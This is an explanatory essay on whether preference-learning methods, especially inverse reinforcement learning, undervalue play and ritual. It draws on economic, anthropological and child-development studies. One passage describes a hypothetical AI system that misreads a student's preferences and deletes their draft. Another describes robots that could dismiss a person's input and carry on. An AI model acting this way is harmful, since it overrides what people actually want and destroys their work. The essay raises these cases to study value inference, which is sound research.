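# Do preference-learning methods undervalue play, ritual and other apparently unproductive activity?

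## What the question asks, and what would count as undervaluing

Preference learning means estimating what people value from their choices, behavior, ratings and spending. Economists use it to judge policies and compare living standards, and AI developers use it to train systems to act as people want. The methods are easiest to apply when people want something for what it brings about, like a shorter commute or a correct answer. They are harder to apply to games, festivals, fasts and idle time with others, because much of any value these activities have lies in doing them. Whether the usual methods give such activities too little weight is a question about measurement.

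*Celebrations as Social Investments* (Rao, 2001) reports that festivals account for over 15 per cent of a household's yearly spending in rural India, and remarks that economists had never studied festivals. Even very poor families spend money on such events. The World Bank's *How do the poor spend their money* cites the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, who found that more than 99 per cent of extremely poor households in Udaipur, a district of Rajasthan, spent money on a wedding, a funeral or a religious festival.

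Suppose a family pays for part of a feast, walks in the procession for two evenings and carries a heavy lamp the long way round the temple. Afterwards they say that it was exhausting and that they would not have missed it. An economist reading the household's accounts finds the prices of rice, cloth and a drummer, but no entry for the two evenings. Another economist, who looks only at choices, infers that the festival was worth at least as much to them as the bicycle they could have bought with the same money. A researcher who fits a model of planning to the family's movements finds that they carried the lamp three times further than they needed to. Either they like long routes, or they planned badly, or they wanted something the model leaves out. If a survey team asks them to rate the festival from one to five, the score offsets their exhaustion against their devotion, and nobody can tell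 from it how much each counted.

### Play, ritual and the look of uselessness

Discussions of play usually start with the Dutch historian Huizinga (1949), who described it in *Homo Ludens* as a free and absorbing activity that stands outside ordinary life, keeps to its own limits of time and place, follows fixed rules and is "connected with no material interest". He criticised theories that explain play as practice for adulthood or a release of surplus energy. He argued that they all assume play must serve something other than play, and so they don't explain why it is fun.

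The French writer Roger Caillois thought this definition both too broad and too narrow. In *The Structure and Classification of Games*, he pointed out that the clause about material interest excludes casinos, lotteries and horse races, though people plainly play at those. He kept freedom, separateness and rules as the marks of play. He also gave the name *ludus* to the taste for binding oneself with arbitrary and deliberately hindering conventions to reach a "perfectly useless" result. Anyone who plays patience has this taste, because they want the cards in order but choose not to turn the pack face up and sort it, which would take a minute. In *Play*, the cognitive scientist Schulz (2025) makes the same feature central, loosely defining play as the willing pursuit of seemingly unnecessary costs.

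Play here means activity that people take up largely for its own sake, often with goals or obstacles they set themselves. A poker player who also wants to win money can still be playing in this sense.

Huizinga saw no formal difference between play and ritual, since the card table and the temple are both places set apart from ordinary life, with special rules inside, though he allowed that a rite, unlike a game, brings duty with it. Anthropologists have since emphasized a different feature. Sosis (2025), in *Ritual*, starts from the anthropologist Roy Rappaport's definition of rituals as more or less invariant sequences of formal acts and utterances that the performers did not devise themselves. He adds causal opacity, which means that an observer cannot work out from the acts how they bring about their outcome. For example, shaking hands eases a meeting between strangers, but nobody can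 say why. McKay and Whitehouse go further in *Religion and Morality*, arguing that the link between a ritual's acts and its stated goals cannot be explained in physical terms even in principle. When anthropologists ask participants for their reasons, they tend to cite tradition or the ancestors. A ritual is therefore a prescribed, usually shared sequence of acts whose form matters but is not explained by any physical effect of the acts.

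*Are Rituals Causally Opaque?* uses ritual fasting and drug use to question whether opacity is necessary to ritual. Fasting does have physical effects that anyone can feel. But hunger does not explain why a fast ends at sunset and not at four o'clock, so the definition still holds if one applies it to the form of the fast and not to every effect of going without food.

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that some rituals are meant to produce results. *When Rituals Fail* (Hong, 2025) treats ritual as ineffective technology. People who pray for rain want rain, and some ethnographic accounts describe communities that beat or even executed rainmakers who failed to bring it. An analyst who classified such a rite as "valued for its own sake" would misunderstand the people performing it, and if they lost interest on learning that it cannot work, a low valuation might not be a mistake.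 Weddings and sporting events, which Hong deliberately excludes from his definition, are probably better test cases because few people attend them to bring about a physical effect such as rain.

For measurement purposes, play and ritual share process value, which is the value of doing something, or of how one does it, as distinct from the value of the result. For example, someone playing patience gains nothing if a friend sorts the pack for them.

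None of this makes the activities unproductive. Caillois called play "an occasion of pure waste" in *Man, Play and Games*, but his definition, as quoted in PGpedia's *Man, Play and Games*, is a narrower claim about goods: play creates no wealth, at most moves property among the players, and leaves things as they were at the start. Evidence is needed to tell whether an activity also yields something less visible. In the three villages that Rao studied, neither entertainment nor public spirit seemed enough to explain how much households spent on festivals. Other things equal, households that spent more paid less for food, had higher status and were invited to more meals. The comparison can't fully rule out that well-liked families both spend more and get better prices, but it is enough to make "unproductive" a doubtful label for a festival.

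Schulz reviews the most popular proposals for a hidden function of play and finds little support for them. Kittens raised without toys grow up to hunt as well as kittens raised with them, and meerkats that play more when young are no better later at hunting or defending territory. There is also little evidence that pretend play improves children's language or social skills. The evidence for a hidden function may be slightly better for small private rituals. *Rituals decrease the neural response to performance failure* describes ritual as an "economic cost problem", since people spend time and energy on it for no direct benefit. In the experiment, sequences of actions invented in the laboratory reduced the brain's response to mistakes.

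Hidden benefits have to be demonstrated case by case, and finding one does not remove the value of doing the activity itself. Dancing at a festival can be worthwhile in itself even if the festival also lowers the price of rice.

### Three families of method

The revealed preference approach infers what people prefer from what they choose. Online services keep a thin record of those choices, called engagement, which consists of clicks, viewing time and return visits. The closest method in AI is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers supply a reward function, which assigns numbers to states, actions or histories to represent how good they are for the person. The system then learns how to collect as much reward as it can. The inverse method infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, given assumptions about how the person plans. Gabriel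 (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that many reward functions fit any given behaviour, so an analyst has to make controversial assumptions about human rationality before drawing conclusions.

Chatbot developers rely mostly on judgements in which people, or other AI systems, compare and rank a model's outputs. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and use its scores to train the first. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, describes several variants of this method and the broader objection that preferences are a poor stand-in for values. That objection would apply even if preferences were measured perfectly.

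Welfare measures quantify how well a person or a country is doing. Some add up output or spending, some put a price on hours of leisure, and some rely on people's own reports of their happiness, life satisfaction or momentary feelings (subjective well-being). These measures overlap a good deal with revealed preference. *The Econ within or the Econ above* notes that preference satisfaction is still the dominant welfare criterion in economics. A mistake in reading preferences can therefore easily end up in a welfare figure.

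### What to check the methods against

A method undervalues the festival if the festival is worth more than the figure the method records. Showing this requires other evidence of the festival's worth, and every possible source of that evidence has problems.

Asking people to rate how an activity feels works poorly for rituals, which mix pleasure and distress in ways that a single scale cannot capture. Kapitány, Kavanagh and Whitehouse (2020), in *Ritual morphospace revisited*, analysed 651 rituals from 74 cultural groups and found practically no correlation (0.01) between the peak intensity of pleasant and of unpleasant feeling. They add that people may later see a painful initiation as a good thing. An hourly mood report and a report a month later could therefore disagree about the same rite, and the reports alone give no reason to believe one over the other.

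People also misreport their behaviour in surveys. The economist Devin Pope tracked roughly 2.1 million American phones from April 2019 to February 2020 and found that 5 per cent of Americans attended worship weekly, while about 22 per cent say in surveys that they do (Becker Friedman Institute, *Religious Worship Attendance in America*). Some worshippers leave their phones at home, so the true gap may be smaller. One possible reason for the gap, according to Chicago Booth Review's *What Can Cell Phone Data Reveal About Religious Worship in the US?* (2024), is that people adjust their answers to fit social norms. Someone who overstates how often they attend may well also overstate how much they get out of it, though the study measured only attendance.

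The next candidate is considered judgement, meaning what people would want if they had the facts and reasoned well. Behavioural economists often try to reconstruct such preferences by correcting for errors in people's choices. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this presupposes a perfectly rational chooser inside the actual person, which psychology gives no reason to believe in. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the practice by basing it on structural rationality, roughly coherence among a person's attitudes, which does not require an inner chooser.

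Play poses a particular difficulty because the answer depends on how much the reconstruction may correct. If it corrects only factual and logical errors, any end passes, including a "perfectly useless" one. Some philosophers think reason should also rule out some ends. Gabriel gives their standard example of a person who spends their life counting blades of grass at the cost of health and friendships, a goal these philosophers judge worthless. A test that rejects grass counting solely because the goal is worthless might also reject playing patience, which would settle the question about play before anyone looked at the evidence.

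The remaining evidence is what people give up, whether money, time, comfort or other opportunities. Sacrifices are harder to exaggerate than answers, but revealed preference already uses them as evidence, so they can't provide an independent check on it. They also depend on means, since a poor family can't give up much money however much it cares. And people make sacrifices for mixed reasons. According to Rao's *Poverty and public celebrations in rural India*, celebrations maintain reputations and networks of obligation, and they are also places to compete for status. When each family spends to keep up with its neighbours, a village can spend more in total than it would lose if everyone cut back together.

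A field study in Mauritius, which McKay and Whitehouse describe in *Religion and Morality*, shows how two of these measures can disagree. Researchers compared a Hindu ritual of singing and collective prayer with an ordeal in which participants pierced their bodies, dragged heavy structures and climbed a mountain to a temple. They paid everyone about two days' salary and let them donate any part of it anonymously to the temple. People who had gone through the ordeal gave significantly more, and those who reported more pain tended to give more. Participants reporting their experience in the moment would rate the ordeal near the bottom of the scale. The donations suggest they valued it more highly than that, although a gift to a temple doesn't measure what the ritual was worth to the giver and may express loyalty or gratitude instead.

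The claim that a method undervalues an activity is most convincing when measures of value with unrelated weaknesses agree. For example, people might give up a lot for the activity in private, where status is not at stake, and still endorse it months later.

### Three kinds of error, and what "systematic" demands

"Undervalue" covers several mistakes. Suppose four friends play cards every Thursday for a small pot, and an evening is worth 10 to one of them on some agreed scale, with 8 for the playing and the company and 2 for the chance of winning.

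Omission means that the activity is not in the record, as when a household budget survey has no line for a Thursday evening of cards. Underpricing means that the activity is recorded at too low a value, as when an analyst counts the evening at 3, the cost of the beer and a share in a new pack of cards. The two look similar in a national total, but correcting an omission requires a new survey question, while correcting underpricing requires a better estimate of what the evening is worth.

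Misattribution is harder to spot. Here the analyst counts the full 10 but credits all of it to the pot, which overvalues the pot by exactly as much as it undervalues the playing. Checking the total would therefore reveal no error, and every prediction about who turns up on Thursday may be right as well. The mistake becomes apparent when someone acts on it, say by giving the player the average winnings and cancelling the game. Misattribution can also favour the activity, for example if a researcher credited a family's gain from cheaper food to the joy of the procession.

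Preference-learning methods *systematically* undervalue play and ritual only if the error runs in the same direction across methods and cases, so a few such mistakes would not be enough to show it. There is reason to doubt that it does, because status contests push festival spending above what the festival is worth to the village as a whole, and addiction can make gamblers spend more hours at the tables than those hours are worth to them.

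To count as undervaluing play, the error also has to be proportionally larger than the error for ordinary goods. Most people who buy a loaf of bread would have paid somewhat more for it, so spending data understate the value of bread too. If they understate the value of the card evening in the same proportion, the problem is with spending data in general and isn't specific to play.

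## How inverse reinforcement learning reads an inefficient action

Inverse reinforcement learning has to account for wasted effort more directly than the other methods. If someone went farther than they needed to, either the inferred reward function or the assumptions about how they plan must explain the extra distance.

Suppose a child has to fetch a key from the other side of a room. Walking straight there takes 4 steps, and hopping there in a spiral takes 12. The child makes the trip ten times and hops in a spiral on five.

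### From a path to a reward

An analyst starts with the observed behaviour, here five straight trips and five spirals, and assumes a planner, which is a rule for how the child's wants lead to movements. The analyst also needs a set of candidate reward functions. These are usually weighted sums of features, such as the distance covered or the gap to an obstacle, so choosing a candidate means choosing the weights. Given the planner, the analyst works out how probable each candidate makes the behaviour and keeps the one that makes it most probable. Bayesian versions keep all the candidates and adjust the probability of each. Copying the child's movements would be simpler, but a reward function still applies in a room with a different shape, where the copied movements would be no use.

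Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the problem in 2000, looked for the reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour beats every alternative by a margin, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts. This suits an expert who always does the same thing. A child who splits the trips evenly gives the analyst no winner. Most later work assumes Boltzmann rationality instead, on which people choose better paths more often without always choosing the best:

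P(path) ∝ exp(β · U(path))

Here U is the total reward along a path, and β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. At β = 0 all paths are equally likely, and as β grows the person comes to take the best one almost every time. The log-odds of choosing one path over another equal β times the difference in their U.

Let each step cost the child c, and let the spiral bring an enjoyment worth g, a reward that belongs to the route and not to the place where it ends. Both routes end with the key, so the value of the key cancels out. The spiral has 8 extra steps, which gives

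log-odds of the spiral = β · (g − 8c)

Five spirals in ten trips give log-odds of zero. Any combination of β, g and c that makes the right-hand side zero fits the trips equally well, and no other combination fits better.

### Three readings of the same ten trips

Several combinations of values give zero. If β = 0, c = 1 and g = 0, each step carries a penalty of 1 and there is no game, but the child picks routes at random. If c = 0 and g = 0, there is still no game, and the child plans perfectly well but doesn't mind effort. If c = 1 and g = 8, the child enjoys a game just enough to offset the 8 steps it takes. Under each reading, each route has a probability of one half.

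They have different implications once somebody wants to help. Suppose a helper can fetch the key, steer the child onto the direct path, or clear the floor so that the spiral takes half the effort. The table gives the child's average gain per trip, measured in steps saved or the equivalent in fun, with β = 1 for the child who enjoys the game.

| Reading of the child | Fetch the key | Steer to the direct path | Halve the effort of the spiral |
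|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Does not mind effort | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enjoys a game worth 8 steps | 4 | 0 | 6 |

A helper who thinks the child is choosing at random should fetch the key. If the child doesn't mind effort, help with the route has no value, and the helper should do something else. If the child is playing, the best help is to clear the floor, which makes the game easier without ending it.

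Fetching the key for the playful child still does some good, though the benefit is 4 instead of 6, because according to the formula a child who plays half the time is no better off playing than walking. If the game were worth 15 steps, the child would hop almost every time, and a helper who fetched the key would leave the child 3 worse off than with no help.

The tie also depends on how often the child plays. A child who takes the spiral on only two trips in ten could have no interest in games and a β of 0.17, or could enjoy a game worth 7 steps and have a β of 1.39. The analyst can therefore mistake occasional play for carelessness and give it no value. Frequent play is harder to miss, because a model that penalizes each step and includes no game never gives the longer route more than a 50% chance. If the child took the spiral on 70 trips in 100, that record would be about 3,700 times more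 probable under the best-fitting model with a game than under the best one without.

More varied observations would also help. If the spiral grew to 20 steps, the playful child would almost stop using it, while the other two would use it as often as before. If someone put a sweet on one of two equally long routes, the child who doesn't mind effort would take the route with the sweet, while the random chooser would still ignore it. These two small experiments could separate all three readings, as long as the child follows the Boltzmann model with the same β for every choice.

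### What behaviour alone cannot settle

That last condition is strong, because a child might choose carefully between sweets but carelessly between routes, in which case the experiment with the sweet reveals nothing about the spiral. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped all such restrictions and let the planner be any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. They proved that every reward function then fits every pattern of behaviour. The one-line proof is that one possible planner ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour regardless. More observation doesn't help, since they already assume that the analyst knows what the person would do in every situation.

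Scientists usually deal with problems like this by preferring the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Among the simplest explanations of the child's behaviour they would find these:

- The child wants nothing and just does these things.
- The child wants every single movement it makes, for its own sake, and never looks further ahead.
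- The child hates every movement it makes and always picks the worst one available.

These explanations are all short because each adds only a line or two to the information that any explanation needs to reproduce the behaviour. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also adds very little, so the explanation that a child is seeking fun is about as simple as the explanation that the child is trying to avoid fun and doing it incompetently. Whatever a helper does on this evidence, some reward function compatible with the evidence makes that choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

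The part of the argument about sensible explanations is less certain, because Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that these are longer than the absurd ones. Their reasons are that a sensible explanation has to state how strong each human bias is and when it operates, and that people's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person. The lengths also depend on the programming language, though they argue that sensible explanations are longer in any language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

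The theorem does not single out play. An analyst who accepted the first absurd explanation would assign the spiral no value, and one who accepted the second would conclude that the child wanted every hop and stumble. The paper's own example is a poker game in which Alice calls a bet. Her call is consistent with two motives, that she thinks she will win money or that she expects to lose and wants to flatter Bob. The example does not include enjoyment of poker as a possible motive.

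A milder ambiguity remains even when the analyst knows the planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour fixes the reward only up to "a state-dependent potential". Roughly, one can add a bonus when the child enters a square and subtract it when the child leaves, without changing the child's choices. Suppose the child gets a reward of 4 on reaching the key. A reward of 1 for each step closer to the key and −1 for each step away adds up to the same 4 along any route and predicts the same trips. But if a helper brings the key over, a child who wants to have it gets 4, while a child who likes approaching it gets nothing. Confusing these rewards is misattribution, but it doesn't change the estimate of g, because the adjustment is the same for both routes.

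In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that inverse reinforcement learning fails to separate something's intrinsic value from the difference it makes to other things the person values. This can make people seem to value an activity for its own sake more than they do. In his example, an analyst who sees Miriam get a flu vaccine may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. Similarly, a child who hops to train for a sack race could be mistaken for one who loves hopping. De Font-Reaulx suggests inferring people's values from their other values as well as their behaviour, for instance by first finding out that the child has a race on Saturday.

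### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that analysts need "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about what people plausibly want and how well they plan. Analysts can't get these from observation, although people rely on them constantly when they judge each other and often agree.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how few assumptions are needed to infer a person's reward function. They had a neural network learn the planner from data while assuming that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That assumption alone doesn't rule out someone who consistently seeks the worst outcome, so they also assumed either that the person plans nearly optimally or that the analyst already knows the reward function for some of the tasks. Simulated demonstrators, some of them short-sighted,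 overconfident or easily tempted, moved around small grids with seven rewarding or penalising squares. The researchers scored each method by how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would collect using the inferred reward function.

Assuming perfect rationality gave 67 per cent on average, and assuming Boltzmann rationality gave 80 per cent. Learning the planner gave about 86 per cent with the near-optimality assumption and 90 per cent with some known rewards. With neither, the score fell to between −4 and 3 per cent, so the 86 per cent result depended almost entirely on the assumption. The network also planned less accurately than an exact method, which reached 98 per cent for optimal demonstrators while the learned planners reached about 87. Shah and colleagues judged that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

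Later work has largely removed that loss. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) skips the planner and trains a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, using examples where both are known. With 5,000 such examples, the method came close to the maximum for every type of demonstrator on the same benchmark. In a robotics simulation, it also recovered the goal of moving an object from gestures that only reached towards the target. The method requires people to behave in use as they did in training, and someone to supply the true rewards for the training examples. A simulator can supply them for a grid, but for the hopping child somebody would first have to know what the hopping is worth.

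The robot can also ask the person. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own β, so that someone can be careful about one thing and careless about another. They point out that demonstrations can't distinguish a person who doesn't care about a feature from one who wasn't attending to it. This is close to the problem of telling the child who doesn't mind effort from the random chooser. Their method relies on people keeping a feature fairly constant when they are trying to control it. The child's path length jumps between 4 and 12, so the robot would say that it is uncertain about path length and ask for more demonstrations with that in mind. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, asking such questions recovered people's rewards better than asking random ones.

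However, the robot can only ask about features on its list, and Merker and colleagues use a language model to narrow that list to features relevant to the task. A model asked what matters when fetching a key could easily leave out hopping. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses what people say to determine which features the reward function contains and their demonstrations to determine the weights, which may suit play better. A child who announces "I'm a kangaroo" supplies the missing feature, and the analyst can then estimate its weight from the ten trips.

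### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

No planner describes people exactly, so it matters how much small errors in it distort the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small difference between a person's behaviour and the assumed planner can make the squared error in the inferred reward more than half the largest possible. But the proof relies on a contrived person who deviates from the model at exactly the actions the analyst happened to record.

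The optimistic result requires a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for an option rises, the option can't first become less likely to be chosen and then more likely. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the gap between the real and assumed planners. Hong and colleagues also found that the inferred reward improved as the assumed planner came closer to the real behaviour, both in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft. They used simulated biases and then the recorded play of ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash.

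This is somewhat reassuring, but the constant can be large. If β = 1 and the game may be worth anything from 0 to 16 steps, the key example meets the condition with a constant of about 6,000. The guarantee is weak because a child who nearly always takes the same route reveals little about the strength of the preference. Hong and colleagues also assume that the correct planner would single out one true reward, so their result doesn't address Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

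The link between variety and information explains a surprising result in Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), *Human irrationality*. They simulated people with various biases and found that, for most biases, some irrationality revealed more about the reward than perfect rationality did, provided the analyst modelled the bias correctly. In their driving example, a driver who plans well ahead merges the same way however much they care about speed, but a short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed leaves the road to overtake, which reveals the preference. Similarly, a perfectly rational child hops every time whether the game is worth 9 steps or 100. With β = 0.5, the child hops on 62 per cent of trips if the game is worth 9 steps and on 88 per cent if it is worth 12, so the analyst can tell the two values apart.

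Chan and colleagues simulated everyone in their study, partly because nobody has a list of real people's true rewards to check the answers against. Treating these biased people as Boltzmann-rational could give worse results than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the initial guess. In many cases, it was enough to get the type of bias right without its exact strength. In one grid, a short-sighted walker heads for a small reward nearby because it doesn't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger one. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the larger one. If the nearby reward were a game, this mistake would overvalue play.

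The child may also still be learning which route is more fun. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove that if an analyst assumes only that a learner's average loss shrinks towards zero, the analyst can be sure of recovering at most the best action, not the size of the preference. If the learner settles into Boltzmann choices with a known β, the analyst can recover the rewards from how often the learner chooses each action, once the rewards' total is fixed. An estimate such as "a game worth 8 steps" therefore depends on the Boltzmann assumption. Without it, the trips could at most have shown which route the child prefers.

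### Whether the error runs against play

If the candidate rewards include a term for the game and the analyst leaves the weight on effort free, the Boltzmann formula does not push the value of play down. The estimate of g rises with how often the child hops. The method errs against play in particular only if the analyst leaves out playful goals or always gives effort a negative weight. Researchers have done both, but mostly in tasks that did not involve play.

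In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) tested a robot that could not represent the demonstrator's goal. It could consider only three features of a movement: its efficiency, its distance from a table and its distance from a laptop. They gave it a perfect demonstration of keeping a cup away from a person's body. The robot found all the candidate rewards about equally likely and gave the most weight to the lowest values of β, so it treated flawless behaviour as noise. Bobu and colleagues intended this as a safeguard, since a low β can warn the robot that it has missed something. They suggest that it could then stop and ask, or in some settings dismiss the person's input and carry on. If the person were a child at play, dismissing the input would mean that the robot learned nothing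 about the game. Bobu and colleagues also warn that with a richer set of candidates the robot may find a passable explanation and mistake the missing goal for slight noise.

Many of these studies leave out more than particular goals. Shah and colleagues let the reward depend on which square a person occupies but not on what the person does there, so it can't express a preference for hopping over walking. In the Lunar Lander experiments, the only unknown was the position of the landing pad, so someone who enjoyed swooping about would have counted as a poor pilot, even though Lunar Lander is a game. Part of the motive for such restrictions is technical. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a popular family of methods generally can't determine the reward without stronger assumptions, such as rewards that depend only on states. That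 paper allows rewards for actions and resolves the ambiguity in other ways, such as fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in advance. If an analyst chose standing still as the anchor and set its reward to zero, idling would be worth nothing by convention, and it would be a mistake to read that zero as a finding.

Even within a single study, Bobu and colleagues treat effort differently depending on how people teach the robot. When people push the robot's arm to correct it, the researchers add a fixed penalty for the person's exertion, on the grounds that people would rather the robot did the job unaided. That is plausible for corrections, but it would be wrong for someone dancing with the robot. When people demonstrate a whole movement, the researchers instead estimate the weight on efficiency from the data, and in one example it is zero.

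*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that assuming the wrong β rescales the whole reward function, which would leave the game worth the same number of steps as before. But if the analyst has fixed the penalty for each step at 1, the error changes only the estimate of g. For the child who hops on two trips in ten, the game's estimated value is 6.6 steps with β = 1 and 1.1 with β = 0.2. For a child who hops on seven trips in ten, the same change in β raises the estimate from 8.8 to 12.2. An analyst who thinks people are more careless than they are will therefore undervalue games that people play less than half the time and overvalue those they play more often than that.

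Assuming the wrong planner can also make the method undervalue or overvalue an activity, even with no restriction on the rewards. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that the Boltzmann assumption reliably identifies the best course of action only for people who take it more often than any other. People who would be happiest spending their evenings with friends but usually stay late at work don't meet that condition, so the method would undervalue their time with friends. Shah and colleagues describe the opposite mistake. A student plans badly and writes through the night to meet a deadline. An analyst who attributes this to a weakness for short-term rewards may infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and an AI system trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

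An analyst can also miss play after including it among the possible explanations. When several explanations fit the behavior equally well, observing it doesn't change a Bayesian analyst's odds between them. Someone who gives the playful explanation a 1 in 20 chance before the first trip, because children sent to fetch keys are usually just fetching keys, will still give it 1 in 20 after the tenth.

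## How people recognise play and ritual in the same behaviour

Human observers, including young children, do better than an analyst who stays at 1 in 20. Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, showed 24 children aged three to six a cartoon in which one character ran straight to a box to get a key while another hopped there in a spiral. In a second story, one character picked up firewood from the ground while another jumped for sticks out of reach on a tree. In a third, one character had lit a single lift button and the other had lit fifteen. The experimenter said that one of the two would "just do what they're supposed to do" and the other would play, and then asked who was playing. Fourteen children chose the wasteful character all three times, nine chose it twice and one never did, for a total of 60 out of 72 answers.

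The children's choices are weaker evidence than they seem. The children knew that exactly one character was playing, so they only had to find the odd one out. Chu and Schulz concede that children might have picked the same character if asked who was "naughty" or "silly". The wasteful movements were also more eye-catching, and the experimenter in the room knew which answer the researchers expected. Chu and Schulz treat the result as suggestive and rely more on children's own behaviour.

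### What children do when they play

In the second experiment, 38 four- and five-year-olds fetched things from two rooms. One room had pencils in a cup on a low desk and more pencils stuck to the wall, some so high that a child had to jump for them. The other had a box of stickers at the centre of a spiral of dots on the carpet. Each child was asked for help before entering one room and invited to play a game of getting the object before entering the other.

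When they were helping, 31 of the 38 took the easy way, but when they were playing, 25 of the 38 took a harder one. The contrast was clearest with the stickers, where 12 of the 19 players made a detour and none of the 19 helpers did. With the pencils, 13 of 19 players and 7 of 19 helpers went for the wall, a difference that could be due to chance.

Chu and Schulz call the players' behaviour "conditionally efficient", meaning that the child takes on a needless constraint and then meets it with as little effort as possible. All 13 who wanted a pencil from the wall reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who avoided the direct line to the stickers kept to the spiral. A child moving at random would have left the spiral as readily as the straight line. Six children walked the spiral twice, and one went round five times, at one point putting the stickers back in the box to go again.

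The third experiment replaced fetching with searching. A ball was equally likely to be in a single drawer on one side of the room or in one of twelve drawers on the other. A child opens 4.25 drawers on average when starting with the single drawer, and 9.75 when starting with the twelve. A second version used toys with two and eight buttons, and the child had to find the button that played music. At first the children needed the ball for a ramp, or the music to make a puppet dance. Then the experimenter proposed hide-and-seek with the other set of materials and asked which side they wanted to play on. The table shows how many chose the larger side.

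| Group | Needed the object | Played hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Four- and five-year-olds, original study | 9 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Four- and five-year-olds, replication | 10 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Three-year-olds | 17 of 29 | 22 of 29 |

Most of the older children understood the difference in effort. In the original study, 29 of 40 named the smaller side when asked where they would look if they "really wanted" to find the target, as did 30 of 40 in the replication. Only 12 of the 29 three-year-olds did, so the youngest may just have liked the bigger shelf. Chu and Schulz also allow that three-year-olds might turn any task into play.

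Hide-and-seek always came second in this experiment, so the children might have wanted a change. Some may also have picked the twelve drawers because one drawer left them nothing to seek, but that would still mean they wanted to seek.

### Why one setting is not enough

In the replication, the older children chose the larger side on 40 of 80 occasions. An analyst who ignored the instructions would see the same even split that makes the hopping child hard to interpret. But the log-odds of choosing the larger side were −1.1 when the children needed the object and +1.1 when they played. If they disliked effort equally and chose equally reliably in both settings, the Boltzmann formula implies that they valued the game twice as much as they disliked the extra effort of searching the larger side. Neither setting alone would show this, because the choices in the first also fit children who have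 no interest in games, and those in the second fit children who always prefer big shelves.

A share well above half, such as 30 of 40, can't be explained by the children being careful when they needed something and careless when they played. The original study's 24 of 40 is not clearly above half, so carelessness might explain that result. Of the 22 children in the two studies who chose the eight-button toy for their game and pressed at least two buttons, 18 pressed them in order around the toy.

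*Fun Isn't Easy* (Chu et al., 2025) reports a similar contrast in two preregistered experiments with 124 children aged 5 to 10. The children chose easier settings when trying to win than when trying to have fun. A designer who watched only the children trying to win could conclude that children want easy games, and would then make the games less fun.

Some people also give up control when they choose a tool for play rather than work. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) asked children and adults which of several machines they would keep. For work, which meant making new kinds of things, 49 per cent of the children and 75 per cent of the adults wanted the machine whose effects were both varied and controllable. For play, those shares fell to 31 and 59 per cent, and more people chose the machine whose effects were varied but not controllable.

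These results don't show that players like effort for its own sake. Chu and Schulz remark that few children would walk twice as far to the school bus for the pleasure of it. They suspect that part of the pleasure of play comes from choosing the effort, since children asked what makes something playful often mention having a choice. The experimenter mentioned play each time, so the results may partly reflect what children think "play a game" means, and they don't show what children do when nobody mentions play. The children were also all visitors to one American museum.

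Adults have fairly specific expectations about what kinds of effort are worthwhile. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), 246 people judged how much fun unfamiliar board games would be before playing them. The paper's model of these judgements includes how much better a player does by thinking than by moving haphazardly. It also includes the game's length, because people expect longer games to be more fun, up to a point. The game they expected to be the most fun has a five-by-five board, and anyone who gets three in a row loses. Changing the penalty on effort into a bonus would not reproduce these judgements, because it would rank the longest and most tedious game highest.

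### When the movement is the goal

Adults who see movements with no visible external goal often conclude that the movements themselves are the goal. In *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, Schachner and Carey (2013) showed 128 American adults an animated character called Tim, who jumped, slid left, came back, jumped and slid right. For 26 of them, the scene also contained coloured balls and boxes, so that Tim seemed to be sorting the balls, and all 26 said he intended to sort them. The other 102 saw the same movements in an empty space. Fifty of them said Tim intended to make the movements themselves, for example "to jump, and then slide". Some said he was dancing or exercising, and one thought he was performing a ritual.

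Other responses suggest that people meant these answers and weren't just politely admitting ignorance. Of the people who named only the movements as the goal, 36 of 43 expected the pattern to continue, compared with 15 of 26, close to chance, among those who had imagined some outside purpose. In a second experiment, a machine pushed a sleeping Tim along the same path, and nobody said that he intended to move that way. The participants also had to say what Tim was keeping secret, which they could not know. Most said that they didn't know or that he had no secret, and none offered the movements as an answer.

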